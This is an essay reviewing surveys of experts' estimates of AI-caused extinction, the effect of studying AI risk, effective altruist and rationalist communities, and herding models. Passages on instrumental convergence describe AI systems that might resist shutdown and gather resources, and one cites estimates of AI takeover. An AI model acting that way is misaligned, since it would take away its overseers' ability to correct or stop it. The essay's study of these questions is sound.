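Most of the apparent contradiction disappears once people can express more than one worry. The order of worries is also similar in the two surveys. In ESPAI, 83% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Disinformation also came first when the UCL team asked researchers to tick all the harms that applied from a list. Grace and colleagues add that concern ratings are ambiguous, since a scenario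 can be worrying because it is likely or because it would be disastrous.

Researchers who are optimistic about AI in general can also give high catastrophe estimates. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

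The criticism of ESPAI is therefore partly right. A probability question raises extinction with people who might never have brought it up, and some may give 5% to a possibility they had not considered before. An open question avoids this and better shows what researchers think about unprompted, but it can't show that they consider extinction unlikely, because it doesn't ask how likely extinction is. ESPAI does not hide disagreement either, since its answers range from 0% to 100% and it asks about ten other scenarios. The natural next step would be to ask the same people both questions, with the open one first so that the mention of extinction could not influence their answers to it.

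## Time spent thinking about AI risk

AI researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give slightly higher extinction estimates than those who have thought little about it. Studying the arguments may raise people's estimates, or worried people may be more likely to study them. One published table shows a very large difference, but its figures conflict with the rest of the same survey.

### The 2023 ESPAI

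Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the direct questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median estimate was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little." The paper includes no group sizes or significance test for this comparison.

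The gap between 5% and 9% probably exaggerates the difference, because so many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The median among people who had thought a lot was 9%, so at most half of them answered 10% or more. Among all respondents, 46.5% did so, averaged over the three versions of the question. If the people who had thought a lot made up 41% of respondents, as group sizes elsewhere in the paper suggest, then at least 44% of everyone else answered 10% or more. The share answering 10% or more was therefore at most six percentage points higher among those who had thought a lot than among everyone else. The gap could be larger for the people who had thought least, since "everyone else" includes those who had thought about it a moderate amount.

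On the five-outcome question about HLMI, the two groups gave the same median for the worst outcome.

| Outcome for humanity | Thought more | Thought less |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 12% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Among people who had thought more about AI risk, the median probability was higher for an extremely good outcome and slightly higher for a moderately bad one. This looks more like a wider spread of expectations than pessimism.

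AI researchers with more experience tended to give slightly lower estimates, though experience in AI research is not the same as time spent thinking about its consequences. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54.4% of those with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% of those with at least ten and 48% of those with at least twenty. These groups overlap, and people with twenty years' experience are also older, so the trend may have nothing to do with what they learned.

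### An impossible table

In an appendix to the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also compare the two groups by the share who gave an extreme outcome a probability above 10%.

| | Thought less (621 people) | Thought more (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcome above 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome above 10% | 34% | 71% |

Taken at face value, this is one of the strongest correlations in the survey, but it conflicts with the main text. The second row implies that 211 people in one group and 790 in the other gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, for a total of 1,001 of 1,734 people, or 58%. According to the main text, only 38% of all respondents gave it 10% or more, even though that figure also counts people who answered exactly 10%.

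About 970 of the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question are in neither group, but they can't plausibly explain the difference. A share of 38% is about 1,030 people, and about 1,000 of those are in the two groups. That leaves only about 30 of the other 970 who could have answered 10% or more. Their share would be 3%, when it should be between 34% and 71%.

The table also conflicts with the medians on the five-outcome question. If a group's median is 5%, at most half of its members can have answered above 5%, so 71% can't have answered above 10%. The row for extremely good outcomes is wrong in both columns. People who had thought more had a median of 15%, so at least half gave more than 10%, but the table gives 41%. People who had thought less had a median of 10%, so at most half gave more than 10%, but the table gives 68%.

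Swapping the two columns would fix the row for good outcomes but not the row for bad ones, because 71% is too high for either group. Relabelling the bottom row as the share of answers above some cut-off would not work either if both groups have a median of 5%, because no single cut-off could then produce 34% in one group and 71% in the other. The pooled 58% matches the 57.8% of all respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which might suggest a cut-off of 5% or more. But then only 34% of the people who had thought less would have reached it, and their median would be below 5%.

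The journal version, published in October 2025, repeats the faulty table unchanged, along with the 38% and the medians. The 38% and the medians agree with each other and with the other results, so readers can rely on them rather than on the 71% and the 34%. The 9% and 5% on the direct questions don't conflict with any other result, but they are reported without the details needed to judge their precision. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could recalculate the table and find the error.

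People who first see examples of rare events tend to give much lower extinction estimates, and the same might be true of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues reply that respondents with more practice in thinking about such risks gave higher estimates. Without the faulty table, the only support for this reply is the difference between 5% and 9%. The reply also assumes that the practice came before the higher estimates, but Grace and colleagues warn in the appendix that people may think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned.

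### Field's survey of 111 experts

People's answers about how much they have thought about AI risk depend on their memory and on what they take "a lot" to mean. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, instead asked people which concepts they knew. He emailed 1,090 people who had published a peer-reviewed paper or worked for at least a year in machine learning, and about 10% replied. He mostly contacted authors at the NeurIPS conference, but also about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded his study.

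Field reports no catastrophe estimates, despite the paper's title. Respondents instead rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. He based the statements on common objections to AI safety work that AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents also rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. The table gives the results for the AI safety ideas.

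| Concept | Meaning | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals | 21% | 63% |
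| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments for high estimates. A system that runs a factory and one that translates novels have different goals, but each would do worse if switched off and could do more with extra computing power. A capable enough system might therefore resist being switched off and gather resources even though nobody gave it those goals. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the concept. But in his results, 21% knew it well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it. Some of the remaining 63% had also heard the term, so more than 37% had heard of it.

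Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People in the "AI as a controllable tool" cluster tend to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People in the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster tend to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The first group usually wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety.

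These are clusters of answers, and Field does not count how many people belong to each. Many belong to neither. In his sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements, which come from different clusters. Someone can consistently agree with both by thinking that the risks deserve attention, but less than they get.

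Field finds that people who are less familiar with AI safety concepts tend to be less concerned about AI risk. Of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

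A handful of AI safety researchers may account for much of this correlation. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them rated the statements. They know the concepts because of their jobs, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Field's percentages imply that everyone else averaged about 1.1 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. If the seven safety researchers averaged 3.5, they would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

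The result about turning AIs off holds up better. Of the about 26 people who knew the concept of scalable oversight, about four (15%) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who did not know the concept. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average score was 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the 15% to only about 21%. Both of these figures are imprecise because they depend on about four people.

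Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject its premises. His data are equally consistent with the reverse explanation, that people who find the subject implausible don't read about it. Learning the term "instrumental convergence" would not answer some respondents' objections. One argued that improvements in computing power cannot simply be extrapolated to human-level intelligence, and another that neural networks will never produce AGI.

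The study also included a small experiment in which Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. Three of the readings were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This is the only evidence here from random assignment, and it is weak because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each one, and none of the readings took more than five minutes.

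### An audience before and after a talk

Longer exposure to the arguments had a clearer effect on an audience at Harvard. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at an hour-long event in March 2026 where Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

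About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after it. The main question was the general ESPAI question with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 chose the same range. The changes depended strongly on how much people had already heard or read about the subject. The table leaves out one attendee who had heard nothing about it.

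| Prior familiarity | People | Raised | Lowered | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Among people who knew a little, the estimates that changed rose by about 20 points on average, which is the width of one range in the middle of the scale. The experts' decline comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

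These results show that an hour of argument can change the answers newcomers give that evening. Kestin and Soares did not have a control group or survey the audience again later, so they can't show how long the change lasted. Audience members may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was one of the two researchers and has a public position on the question. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise among those who answered both would overstate the effect on the whole audience.

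Before the talk, the audience's mean was already three times the 16.2% from the 2023 ESPAI. That 34-point gap is more than five times as large as the change the event produced. The surveys differ in wording and date, and the instruction to assume unimpeded development probably raised the audience's answers, but most of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend a talk about a book with that title.

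Prior familiarity did not correlate significantly with the estimates people gave before the talk. If each exposure to the arguments raised estimates permanently, people who had heard a great deal about them should have given higher estimates than newcomers. Perhaps the effect of a talk fades, or people who keep reading also find good counterarguments. Newcomers may also have needed to be more worried than regular readers to attend at all, which would hide a real effect of earlier reading.

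### Learning or self-selection

ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about AI risk gave an estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for the others. If studying the arguments raises estimates, the first group knows something the others have missed, and its estimate may deserve more weight. The difference could also arise because worried people are more likely to study the risk, in which case the 9% is mostly the estimate they started with.

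Following the same people over time would help to show which explanation is true. Researchers could, for example, ask doctoral students in machine learning for their estimates in their first term and again five years later, then group them by how much they studied AI risk in between. Under either explanation, the final medians in this hypothetical study would match those that ESPAI found.

| | Studied AI risk a lot | Studied it little |
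|---|---|---|
| If study raises estimates | 5%, then 9% | 5%, then 5% |
| If worry leads to study | 9%, then 9% | 5%, then 5% |

If studying AI risk raises estimates, the gap should appear only after the first term, and students who read more should change their estimates more. If both explanations are partly right, there should be a small gap at the start that grows.

Two measurements might still mislead, because people can stop studying. Suppose every student reads one introductory essay, and only those it convinces keep reading. Five years later, the estimates of students who studied a lot have risen from 5% to 9%. This looks like the effect of years of study, but the essay changed their minds before they chose to continue. To detect this, researchers would have to ask for estimates several times in the first year and keep surveying the students who lost interest. If the essay raised some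 estimates and lowered others, the class average might not change.

A confounder, such as the release of an impressive new AI system, could also lead a student both to raise her estimate and to start reading about AI risk. The surest way to address this is random assignment. For example, researchers could offer a paid course on AI risk to a randomly chosen half of the students and compare the two halves' estimates a few years later. The course would need to include the best sceptical arguments, since an experiment with a one-sided course would measure only how persuasive the course was.

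The existing evidence favours self-selection as the main reason people who know the subject well give different estimates from other people, though it does not rule out learning. The Harvard newcomers did change their estimates, but these were already very high when they came to the talk. In the adversarial collaboration, long study hardly changed the sceptics' estimates, though the organisers had chosen them because those estimates were low. In Field's survey, much of the correlation may come from people who chose to study AI risk for a living.

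AI Impacts may be able to provide better evidence without a new survey. Many researchers have answered more than one round of ESPAI, and each receives a private link. If they agreed to have their answers connected, AI Impacts could check whether those who had thought little about AI in one round and a lot in the next had raised their estimates in between or had given high ones from the start.

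## Membership of the effective altruist and rationalist communities

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape around 2011, and many early members cared chiefly about global poverty. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum about improving reasoning and decision-making, where Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long series of essays known as the Sequences. Yudkowsky had already co-founded the institute that became MIRI, so AI was a subject there from the beginning. Many effective altruists came to believe that an additional researcher could do unusual good by working on AI risk, because extinction would prevent every later generation from living and hardly anyone was working on the problem.

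The two communities overlap. In LessWrong's 2024 census, 26% of respondents called themselves members of the effective altruism community and another 31% answered "sorta".

### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on extinction and comparable risks. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people about to attend, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. These attendees' median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34%. AI researchers in the 2024 round of ESPAI gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general question. None of the 59 attendees answered below 5%, the median among AI researchers a year before that round, and nine answered 70% or more.

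The summit question does not mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and pandemics, which should raise its figures relative to estimates for AI alone. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from disasters that technology would cause more indirectly, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The summit question's 2100 deadline should lower its figures relative to those from ESPAI's general question, which has no deadline.

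Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed over control to a successor species that keeps many human values. In the online discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would cause literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover, so a person can have a very high catastrophe estimate and still think humanity will probably survive.

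The middle half of the attendees' estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, a sixfold difference in odds. The attendees' median of 25% and the AI researchers' median of 10% differ threefold in odds, so attendees at opposite ends of that range disagree more with each other than the median attendee does with the median AI researcher.

The attendees' median year for an even chance of AGI was 2033, compared with 2042 for HLMI in the 2024 ESPAI. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, which is an easier standard than HLMI's "every task". They also correlated attendees' AGI dates with their catastrophe estimates, which Grace and colleagues do not publish for ESPAI. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation.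 With 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.5 and zero. The correlation among people in general may be stronger, because nobody in this group gave a date later than 2045 and people who expect AGI much later may give lower estimates.

### Identity, workplace and reading habits

A "member" of these communities may be someone who says they belong, someone who works at an organisation that studies AI risk, or someone who reads the forums and blogs. In a 2025 reader survey by a blog popular with rationalists, 13% of roughly 5,500 respondents called themselves rationalists, 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. Someone can also spend a career on AI safety without identifying with either community.

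The available surveys select people in different ways and ask different questions, as the table shows.

| Survey | What brought people into it | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, February 2026 (59 people) | A leading role in work on extinction risk | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Safety and governance researchers, August 2020 (75) | Workplace | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
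| Staff of AI risk organisations, May 2021 (44) | Workplace | Future loses most of its value because AI does not do what people intended | 30% | 40% |
| LessWrong census, December 2024 (236) | Reading the site or feeling part of it | Catastrophe that kills over 90% of humanity by 2100, any cause | 30% | 39% |
| ESPAI, December 2024 (1,580 in all) | A recent paper at a leading AI venue | Extinction or similar disempowerment by AI | 10% | 18% |

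In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett describe the August 2020 survey. They wrote to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at organisations including MIRI, Open Philanthropy, CSET and Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. This shows only where they worked, and some of them probably had no ties to effective altruism. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the same survey, reports individual estimates from 0.1% to 100%. The median was about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe.

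The organiser of the LessWrong census invites people who only read the site as well as those who call themselves LessWrongers, and 12% of respondents said they did not consider themselves members of the community. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), the invitation to the next round, calls the demographic answers the best view of who uses the site and who is in the community. The 2024 census's catastrophe question does not separate AI from other causes. One reader complained that it contained a double negative, so some of the highest answers may come from people who mistakenly gave the probability of survival.

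The Effective Altruism Survey measures identity most directly, but it asks respondents how much priority a cause deserves. Priority is a poor guide to probability, since someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% can still give it low priority because she sees no way to reduce it. About 1,850 people answered the 2024 survey, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization* reports that respondents rated AI risks and global health highest, and that AI's rating had risen since the previous survey.

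In another report in the series, *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, respondents would on average give 29.7% of resources to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risks, 18.7% to farm animals, 16.0% to other existential risks and the rest to smaller causes. Highly engaged respondents chose a similar division. Many effective altruists are also doubtful about the movement's turn towards the far future. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes its sample as lukewarm about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a leading moral priority.

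### Persuasion among members

Membership could raise a person's estimate in several ways. Members hear the arguments for AI catastrophe early and often, usually from people who find them convincing. They hear friends give estimates of 30% without embarrassment and may copy them. A concerned member may also find work more easily, since 13% of the census respondents had at some point found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community.

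The Harvard event offers some support, since newcomers there raised their estimates after an hour of argument. If that effect lasts, years of reading and conversation could raise estimates much more.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett found some evidence against the idea that the communities simply teach newcomers their founding story. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One scenario was the classic story associated with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field, whereas such teaching should have raised it. Carlier and colleagues caution that these people may only have come to think that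 other catastrophes would happen first, so their total estimates may not have fallen.

Respondents did not agree on a replacement either. The median probabilities for the five scenarios ranged from 10% to 12.5%, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. On a confidence scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6, the median answer was 2. Where people worked probably had some influence on which dangers they feared. Those in government and policy were more concerned about war and misuse, and those in technology about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, though the difference was only about 10% versus 15%.

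Two insiders also misjudged their peers' estimates. Before the results of the May 2021 survey came out, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, guessed that the median probability of a drastically worse future from too little safety research would be 6%, but it was 20%. Rob Bensinger, the MIRI employee who ran the survey, had guessed too high in the 2017 prediction that he recalls in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. If everyone had been repeating a well-known community estimate, both guesses would probably have been closer, although two guesses are thin evidence about a whole community.

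The census could provide a better test, since it asks respondents how many years they have been in the community (the median is five) and how much of the Sequences they have read. An analyst could check whether long-standing members give higher catastrophe estimates than recent arrivals. The organiser also keeps an optional identifying key, which sometimes lets him compare a person's answers across years. Those comparisons would show whether estimates rise after people join.

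### Joining because of a high estimate

Alternatively, people may join these communities because they are already worried about AI. The summit's organisers warn that their sample leans towards people who had concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. A commenter added that the same applies to timelines, since someone who thinks AGI is very far off has little reason to become a leader in AI safety. He also argued that people who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

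A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* compares surveys of this kind to a well-known result about philosophers. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but that does not show that most philosophers are, because believers may be more likely to choose the speciality.

Selection of this kind can produce a very large difference without changing anyone's mind. The 2023 ESPAI answers to the general question had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. Suppose that AI researchers had joined a worried group with a chance proportional to their estimates, so that a researcher at 40% was four times as likely to join as one at 10%. The average estimate inside the group would then be

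(mean² + standard deviation²) / mean = (16.2² + 23²) / 16.2 ≈ 49%

which is well above the summit's 34%. A milder tendency is enough to reach 34%. It would take a group in which the chance of joining rises in a straight line with the estimate and a researcher at 50% is about five times as likely to join as one at 0%. The calculation treats summit attendees as if they came from the same population as ESPAI respondents, which is only roughly true, and it shows only that selection could account for the whole gap.

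Selection explains high estimates better among AI safety workers than among members of these communities. Hardly anyone takes a job in AI safety without thinking the risk is serious, but people join the communities for many reasons. In the 2024 census, 22% of respondents had discovered LessWrong through Yudkowsky's fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and 17% through a link on the blog Slate Star Codex or its successor. Only 5% came from an effective altruism site. Many effective altruists joined because they wanted to help poor people or animals. If these members now give high estimates, many probably formed those estimates after joining, or already had habits of thought that made the arguments persuasive.

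The XPT drew on the same communities, and many of its experts had ties to effective altruism, so the gap between experts and superforecasters reflects community as well as expertise. Comparing AI experts with and without such ties would help to separate the two effects, but the tournament had only about 30 AI experts. An even split would leave about 15 in each group, and both medians would be unstable because estimates ranged from one in a million to more than a third.

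### A shared way of reasoning

The same style of thinking could lead people both to join these communities and to give high estimates. In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, agreement with four statements was quite strongly correlated, and together the statements predicted support for far-future causes quite well. They concerned the importance of the long-term future, pursuing low-probability chances of a large impact, being neutral about risk, and digital minds. Somebody who holds these views is used to following an argument to an unfamiliar conclusion and acting on it.

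Respondents to the LessWrong census show a similar habit on questions unrelated to catastrophe. Their median estimates were 15% that people live in a computer simulation and 25% that someone alive today will reach the age of 1,000. Most people would probably answer near zero to both. Yet the medians were only 1% for the existence of God and 0.1% for supernatural events. Respondents seem willing to take a strange claim seriously when it comes with an argument they regard as compatible with science, and the argument for AI catastrophe is of that type.

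On this explanation, a person with the same habits who had never heard of effective altruism would also give a high estimate after encountering the arguments. This fits the conclusion of Rosenberg and colleagues that trust in theoretical arguments separates the concerned group from the sceptics. But it explains why members take the question seriously better than it explains their estimates. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, and Yudkowsky are both comfortable with long arguments about the far future, yet by early 2023 MacAskill had put the risk at about 3%, below the median AI researcher's 5%, while Yudkowsky appeared to put it above 90%.

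### Insularity and early attention

A critic of the summit survey argued that it was insular because organisers invite people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas, give them memos by central figures in that cluster, then poll them and publish the result as the opinion of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of the thinking on extinction risk and AI safety. Another commenter named five groups that he thought were separate from the organisers' circle: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study safety as a social and political problem, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

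Some members share the complaint. The census organiser asked respondents what the worst thing about LessWrong was and had a language model summarise their written answers. The summary included perceived insularity and "AI overload".

According to a reply on behalf of the survey, the effect the critic described was real but smaller than he suggested. The event selected for concern about extinction, some of the most popular memos stressed the danger that people would seize power with the help of AI, and some attendees answered the survey after reading them. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos were given priority, and many people had probably answered before reading any. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, which does not suggest an enforced opinion. Attendees even leaned slightly towards spending fewer resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the community's traditional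 concern. However, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with the help of AI, the danger those popular memos had stressed.

The members' other defence is that their communities look unusual mainly because they took up the question before most AI researchers did. LessWrong held its first census in 2009, seven years before the first ESPAI, and Carlier, Clarke and Schuett credit Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the original risk scenarios. The safety and governance researchers' median was 10% in August 2020. AI researchers in general gave the same median in December 2024, though they were answering a somewhat different question.

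The communities may also have partly caused the later agreement, since their members have spent years writing, funding and campaigning on the subject. AI Impacts, which runs the ESPAI survey of AI researchers, is not wholly separate from them either. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett included it among the safety and governance organisations they contacted. But researchers outside the communities already gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome in 2016, so they considered the danger real without being members.

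There is a little evidence that early attention led to accurate forecasts, which would give it more weight. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose respondents it describes, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, compared with the 38% of AI researchers who gave 10% or more in the 2023 ESPAI. Their median forecasts for 2025 on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. However, benchmark scores a year ahead are much easier to forecast than the fate of humanity, and in the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with estimates of extinction risk.

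## Deference and herding

Lena is new to AI safety. After reading the main arguments on both sides, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. This is her independent impression, the estimate she reaches from the arguments alone. She then learns that three people whose judgement she trusts say 20%, and when asked for her estimate, she says 15%. She has deferred, meaning that she moved her stated estimate towards theirs because they hold it. Her answer gives their figure about 70% of the weight. If one of them had instead moved her to 15% with an argument she had missed, 15% would be her new independent impression, and she would not have deferred.

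Herding is agreement that people produce by copying one another. Suppose Lena's three friends put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%, and Lena, relying mostly on them, says 15%. A newcomer who hears these figures counts four opinions, although Lena's owes little to her own reading and her friends may all have taken theirs from one person. After a few rounds, everyone in the group may answer between 15% and 20% when only one or two of them worked out an estimate. If safety researchers reached their high estimates this way, the number of people who hold them is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

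### How a cascade starts

Copying others can make sense for each person and still leave the whole group wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not why. To apply its example to AI, suppose that AI is either dangerous or safe, and that both are equally likely initially. Each researcher studies the question privately and reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time. The researchers then take turns announcing "dangerous" or "safe". Each has heard every earlier announcement and wants only to be right.

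The first researcher has only her own conclusion to go on, so she announces it and everyone knows what she found. The second announces his conclusion if it matches hers. If it doesn't, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin to decide which to announce.

Now suppose both have announced "dangerous" and the third researcher has privately concluded "safe". If AI is dangerous, the chance of those two announcements is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, because the second researcher says "dangerous" whenever that is his own conclusion (70%) and half the time when it isn't (15%). If AI is safe, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. The announcements therefore favour danger by 3.05 to 1, while her own conclusion favours safety by only 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Danger is still more likely, at 57%, so she should announce "dangerous" despite her own conclusion.

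The fourth researcher learns nothing from her announcement, because she would have made it whatever she had found. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, a pattern called an informational cascade. The hundredth researcher hears 99 people say "dangerous", but those announcements justify only 75% confidence, the same as the first two alone. If he mistook them for 99 separate findings, he would be practically certain.

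A cascade can easily settle on the wrong answer. After two researchers, the group is in a correct cascade with probability 59.5% and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases, the two disagree and the third researcher is in the same position as the first. The same probabilities apply to each new pair, so the group ends up wrong in 19.5 of every 79 cases, or about 25%. This is only slightly better than a single researcher working alone, who is wrong 30% of the time. If 25 researchers wrote down their conclusions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

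Cascades also break easily. Suppose another researcher, just as reliable as the others, publishes a full analysis showing that she found AI safe. The odds of danger fall from 3.05 to 1.31. The next person who privately concludes "safe" will then say so, and announcements become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with groups that punish dissent, whose conformity survives small shocks. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their median estimate only from 25% to 20% during two months of argument with sceptics. People who had merely joined a cascade should have changed their estimates more.

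Banerjee independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), using the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. General reputation favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine people have private tips favouring B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so she goes by reputation and picks A, and all the others follow. Banerjee concludes that people might do better if the first few could not see one another's choices. The XPT followed a similar principle by having participants forecast alone before they joined teams.

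*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people herd outside economic models. Some patients refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and professional traders in field experiments followed other people's mistakes over their own information.

### Stating a probability

Cascades should be rarer among catastrophe estimates than in the model, because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. If the first researcher says 70%, a second whose own evidence points the other way will say 50%, and one whose evidence agrees will say 84%. A third researcher can then work out what both of them found. According to the 2021 review, a group whose members can see one another's private information eventually settles on the right answer.

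People's stated estimates are seldom that informative. Many round to 5% or 10%, and they may not say how much they have already deferred to others. Joining a safety organisation or staying out of the field is a yes-or-no choice, so the cascade model describes career decisions better than it describes probability estimates.

When people don't say how far they have deferred to others, listeners count some opinions more than once. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by Gregory Lewis, argues for extensive deference but gives an example of this problem. Three equally competent people privately give a claim probabilities of 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. If one of the people at 40% hears the 80% estimate and moves to 60% before speaking, the average rises to 60%, because the first person's opinion now counts one and a half times.

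A commenter on the essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight, in which each person's answer mixes their own observation with the average of earlier answers. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The commenter had not published the simulation, but the effect can be calculated from the rule. If 100 people guess and everyone after the first bases 80% of their answer on the earlier average, the first guess supplies 43% of the final average, which is then only about as accurate as the average of five independent guesses. Deference still makes individuals more accurate, and the hundredth person's typical error is only 40% as large as if they had relied on their own observation.

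### The effective number of opinions

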